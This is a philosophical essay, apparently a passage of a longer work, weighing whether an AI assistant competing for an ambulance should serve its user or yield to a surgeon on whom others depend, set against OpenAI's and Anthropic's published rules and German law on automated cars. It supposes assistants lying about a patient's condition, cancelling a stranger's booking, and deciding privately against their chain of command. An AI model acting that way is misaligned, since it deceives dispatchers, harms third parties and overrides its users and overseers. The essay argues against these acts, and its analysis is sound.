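Booking the ambulance truthfully wrongs nobody, even if somebody else then has to wait. Cancelling the surgeon's ambulance seems much worse, because it takes away help that was already coming to him, although he dies either way. Philosophers disagree about whether harming someone really differs from failing to help, but most people who would let a son save his mother first would not let him drag Fénelon back into the flames to make room for her on the stairs.

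The lie about her breathing is the same kind of act as the cancellation, because it harms whoever would have had the ambulance if everyone had been honest. It also makes the next report of a patient who has stopped breathing a little less believable.

The harder question is whether the assistant may keep the booking. The surgeon has no claim to the woman's ambulance, but the assistant could save eleven people by giving it up. The woman needs it as badly as he does and got it under the same rule that applied to him, which seems enough to let her agent keep it. Anyone who thinks ten extra lives must always count for more will disagree, and will also have to say that the woman herself should cancel if she can.

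Godwin judges actions only by their effects, so his criterion leaves no room for these distinctions. Suppose the surgeon is the *user*, and a stranger with nobody depending on her has already booked the ambulance. By Godwin's 1793 rule, the surgeon's assistant ought to cancel her booking if it can, for the sake of his ten patients. A good lawyer or doctor would not do this for a client. An impartial assistant could therefore treat strangers far worse than one that was loyal to its user but honest with everyone else. This is easy to miss because people usually worry that partiality will hurt outsiders.

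Godwin could reply, along the lines of his 1801 response, that software should not steal ambulances because everybody would be frightened if it did. This objection holds only if people find out. If nobody ever would, the stranger would still lose her ambulance, but Godwin would have no objection left.

### When one breach is a policy

Godwin could weigh a single rescue against a lifelong habit because a son could break the habit of family affection once and keep it afterwards. An AI assistant can hardly make such a one-time exception, because every copy of a model runs on the same weights, the numbers fixed by training. If one copy gives up its user's ambulance to a stranger, other copies in the same position will usually do the same. The assistant is therefore choosing between policies, such as always booking for the user or always giving way to someone on whom many others depend. Users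 can also learn about the policy from a newspaper before they need an ambulance.

Some invented numbers show how this changes the calculation. Suppose that assistants make a million emergency calls a year, and that 50,000 of them save somebody who would otherwise have died. Suppose also that a user competes for an ambulance with someone like the surgeon 100 times a year, and that giving way saves ten extra lives each time. The policy of giving way then saves an extra 1,000 lives a year. But some users will switch off emergency calling when they learn that the assistant may hand their ambulance to somebody more important. If they are typical users, and nobody else calls for them, 500 more people die each year for every one per cent of users who switch it off. The policy therefore does more harm than good if more than two per cent do.

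Impostors make this worse, because once people know what to write to make assistants give way, anybody can write it. Suppose each false claim causes one death, because the ambulance goes to somebody who could have waited instead of to the user.

| False claims a year | Lives gained from giving way | Share of users switching off that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2 per cent |
| 500 | 500 | 1 per cent |
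| 900 | 100 | 0.2 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0 | none needed |

Ten false claims for every true one are enough to cancel the benefit, and people needn't be wicked to make them. A man whose wife can't breathe will say she is a surgeon if he has heard that this works.

An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) dealt with part of this problem by giving quoted text and the output of other programs no authority unless a proper instruction granted them some. An assistant that followed this rule would treat the surgeon's appeal as information, not an order, but would still have to decide whether to believe it. A hospital could issue its surgeons with digital credentials, but these would prove only that the man was a surgeon, not that ten people would die without him. The assistant would need a file on everyone in the neighbourhood to check that claim and to make sure that nobody depended on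 its own user. Even then, it would face the same difficulty in ranking lives that defeated the committee in Seattle.

Parr feared what would happen when a philosopher's principle reached every class of reader. His concern also applies to a popular AI assistant, which reaches more people in a day than *Political Justice* did in Godwin's lifetime.

### When loyalty is also a policy

The scale at which AI assistants operate is also a reason against blind loyalty to users. A pushy relative in a hospital waiting room may delay the other patients by a few minutes. If millions of assistants describe every pain as crushing and request help at the first twinge, dispatchers can no longer tell who is seriously ill.

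Users may lose out when each assistant is loyal to its own user. Suppose a city has 20 ambulances and 15 people fall ill at once, each with a loyal assistant that books two ambulances in case one is late. The first ten patients get two each and the last five get none, although there were enough for everyone. The two sons in Parfit's example face much the same problem when each goes to help his own mother.

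There is also a case for giving way based on users' own interests. Before anyone falls ill, a user doesn't know whether she will be the woman on the floor, the surgeon or one of his patients. For every user who dies under a policy of giving way, eleven other people live. If there were no impostors and few people switched off their assistants, a selfish user equally likely to be any of the twelve would want everybody's assistant to follow this policy, including her own.

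But she would be even safer if everybody else's assistant gave way and hers did not. People in the American surveys wanted the same arrangement for self-driving cars. A company whose assistant gave way would therefore lose customers to rivals whose assistants didn't, and the ambulances would go to the rivals' users more often than to surgeons.

This is a good reason to leave the matter to a rule that binds everyone. If a legislature or an ambulance service decided that certain people should come first, announced it and checked claims to priority, an assistant that followed the rule would not be betraying its user, because it would never have promised to put her ahead of them. Much of the damage described in the habit argument comes from assistants deciding for themselves whom to abandon. A public rule would cause less of that damage, although some frightened users might still shout for a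 neighbour rather than ask the assistant for help.

With a good dispatcher, the assistant could also be loyal to its user without doing much harm. It could argue for its user as strongly as the truth allows, while the dispatcher, who is responsible to all the patients, decided between them. If the dispatcher asked whether anyone else nearby was ill, the assistant would have to answer honestly. It is less clear whether it should volunteer this information. A lawyer usually doesn't have to tell a court about facts that help the other side, but the other side normally has its own lawyer, while the man two streets away may have nobody to call for him.

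### OpenAI's rules

AI companies have published rules that bear on the ambulance case, though none wrote them with it in mind. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

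OpenAI does not want its models to behave like Godwin's rescuer. *Our approach to the model spec*, published in March 2026, describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI instead wants models to follow a chain of command that puts its rules before developers' instructions, and developers' instructions before users', even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI wrote that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This worry about power has no counterpart in the fire case, because Godwin's rescuer makes only a single decision.

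The October revision keeps this approach. In another passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants or what society should choose in future. OpenAI also removed a section called "Love humanity", which it had classed as guidance on style. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, since loving humanity is not a matter of style. Godwin, who wanted people to make philanthropy a passion, would have agreed.

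On these principles a model would book the ambulance, since its user wants it and nothing higher in the chain of command seems to forbid it. But the model is also expected to show strangers some care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. 日本時事新聞's more detailed report, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), adds that care extends beyond the user to people who appear in the work or rely on its results, and that a model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm others more than social norms allow.

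Ordinary norms allow a sick woman to call an ambulance that somebody else could have used, so booking it would need no special permission. Cancelling the surgeon's booking would go far beyond those norms. The word "permission" is odd, because it suggests that a user could agree to harm on a stranger's behalf. OpenAI has also moved the principle about side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, which users can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports the opinion of one of Anthropic's models that it makes no practical difference. A user still could not order the model to kill the surgeon, because OpenAI has kept its ban on helping with acts of violence. But stealing an ambulance with a false message is not violence in the usual sense, and a rule that clearly covers it would be better.

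In the 2025 version, OpenAI told models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That rule is sensible for an assistant that might delete somebody's files, but in the ambulance case inaction gives the ambulance to the surgeon, so it isn't neutral. The rule probably doesn't apply there anyway, since the root-level principles are mostly prohibitions and an honest booking breaks none of them.

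日本時事新聞 reports another useful change: models must treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task appears to be a simulation or a test. A choice between one ordinary woman and a surgeon with ten patients looks like a philosophy exam question, and a model that mistook it for one might experiment with somebody's life.

None of these principles settles who should come first when a user and a stranger need the same scarce thing. Mowshowitz complains that several principles already support the answers to many of the Model Spec's new examples, so those examples don't teach a model what to do in a hard case. The ambulance case is one such hard case. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI also acknowledges its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

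### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic relies more on character and judgment than OpenAI does, and often asks what a conscientious professional would do in Claude's position. Claude's "principals" are the people it works for, including users. Claude should still care about the wellbeing of other people it deals with, but it does not represent them. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without arguing that party's case. Anthropic also expects Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

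This closely fits the view based on professional duty. Claude would book the ambulance for the woman, describe her condition truthfully, and not pose as the surgeon's assistant. Anthropic asks Claude to take "special responsibility" for not causing harm itself. It distinguishes this from intervening to prevent harms nobody has asked Claude to address, which it wants Claude to do much less freely. Godwin in 1793 would have called that distinction an evasion, since the surgeon's patients die either way.

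But Anthropic gives Claude more discretion than a strict professional code would. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider how many people the harm affects, how severe it is and whether Claude would be its direct cause. The surgeon's ten patients could count under the first of these, but the constitution has no formula for weighing them against the user. A model might release the ambulance if it gave great weight to the number of people affected, but it would keep the ambulance if it gave more weight to its role.

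Anthropic also recognises that Claude's choices work like policies, an idea Godwin lacked in 1801, when he was considering one son's choice in one fire. Since Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and asking which response would be best for all of them. For the surgeon's appeal, that group would include real surgeons, frightened husbands and people who don't want to wait. Anthropic adds that copies of the same model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

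### German rules for cars

Germany has gone further than either company in forbidding the comparison of lives. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport minister drew up 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth strictly prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting one victim against another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

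Parliament put part of this into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. A self-driving car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not further weight those lives "on the basis of personal characteristics". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already ruled against trading lives in 2006, when it struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers aboard, even to save people on the ground.

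German law presumably counts a surgeon's profession as a personal characteristic, so a car there could not swerve towards a bricklayer to spare a surgeon. This excludes both of Godwin's reasons for preferring Fénelon. The law can be this strict partly because cars have little time to react and little information about the people in the road. To recognise a surgeon, a car would have to be able to recognise everybody else too, and few people want cars with that ability.

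The statute gives much less guidance on loyalty. On the most natural reading, being a passenger is a matter of where someone is sitting, not a personal characteristic. In 2016, a car magazine reported a Mercedes-Benz manager as saying that the company's cars would save the people inside them. After an outcry, Mercedes-Benz's parent company, Daimler, declared that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. That rules out preferring a passenger because her life is worth more, but it doesn't obviously rule out preferring her because she is the passenger.

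The ethics commission came closer to an answer. Under its ninth rule, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't, so a car can't kill a bystander to save its passenger. The rule forbids harming a stranger for the user's sake, but it would forbid the assistant to cancel the surgeon's ambulance only if we extended it well beyond roads. It wouldn't stop the assistant from booking first, since the woman's chest pain has put nobody else in danger. A company that copied the statute into its assistant would have to make it ignore the surgeon's profession, but would still have to decide whether it should ignore that the woman is its user.
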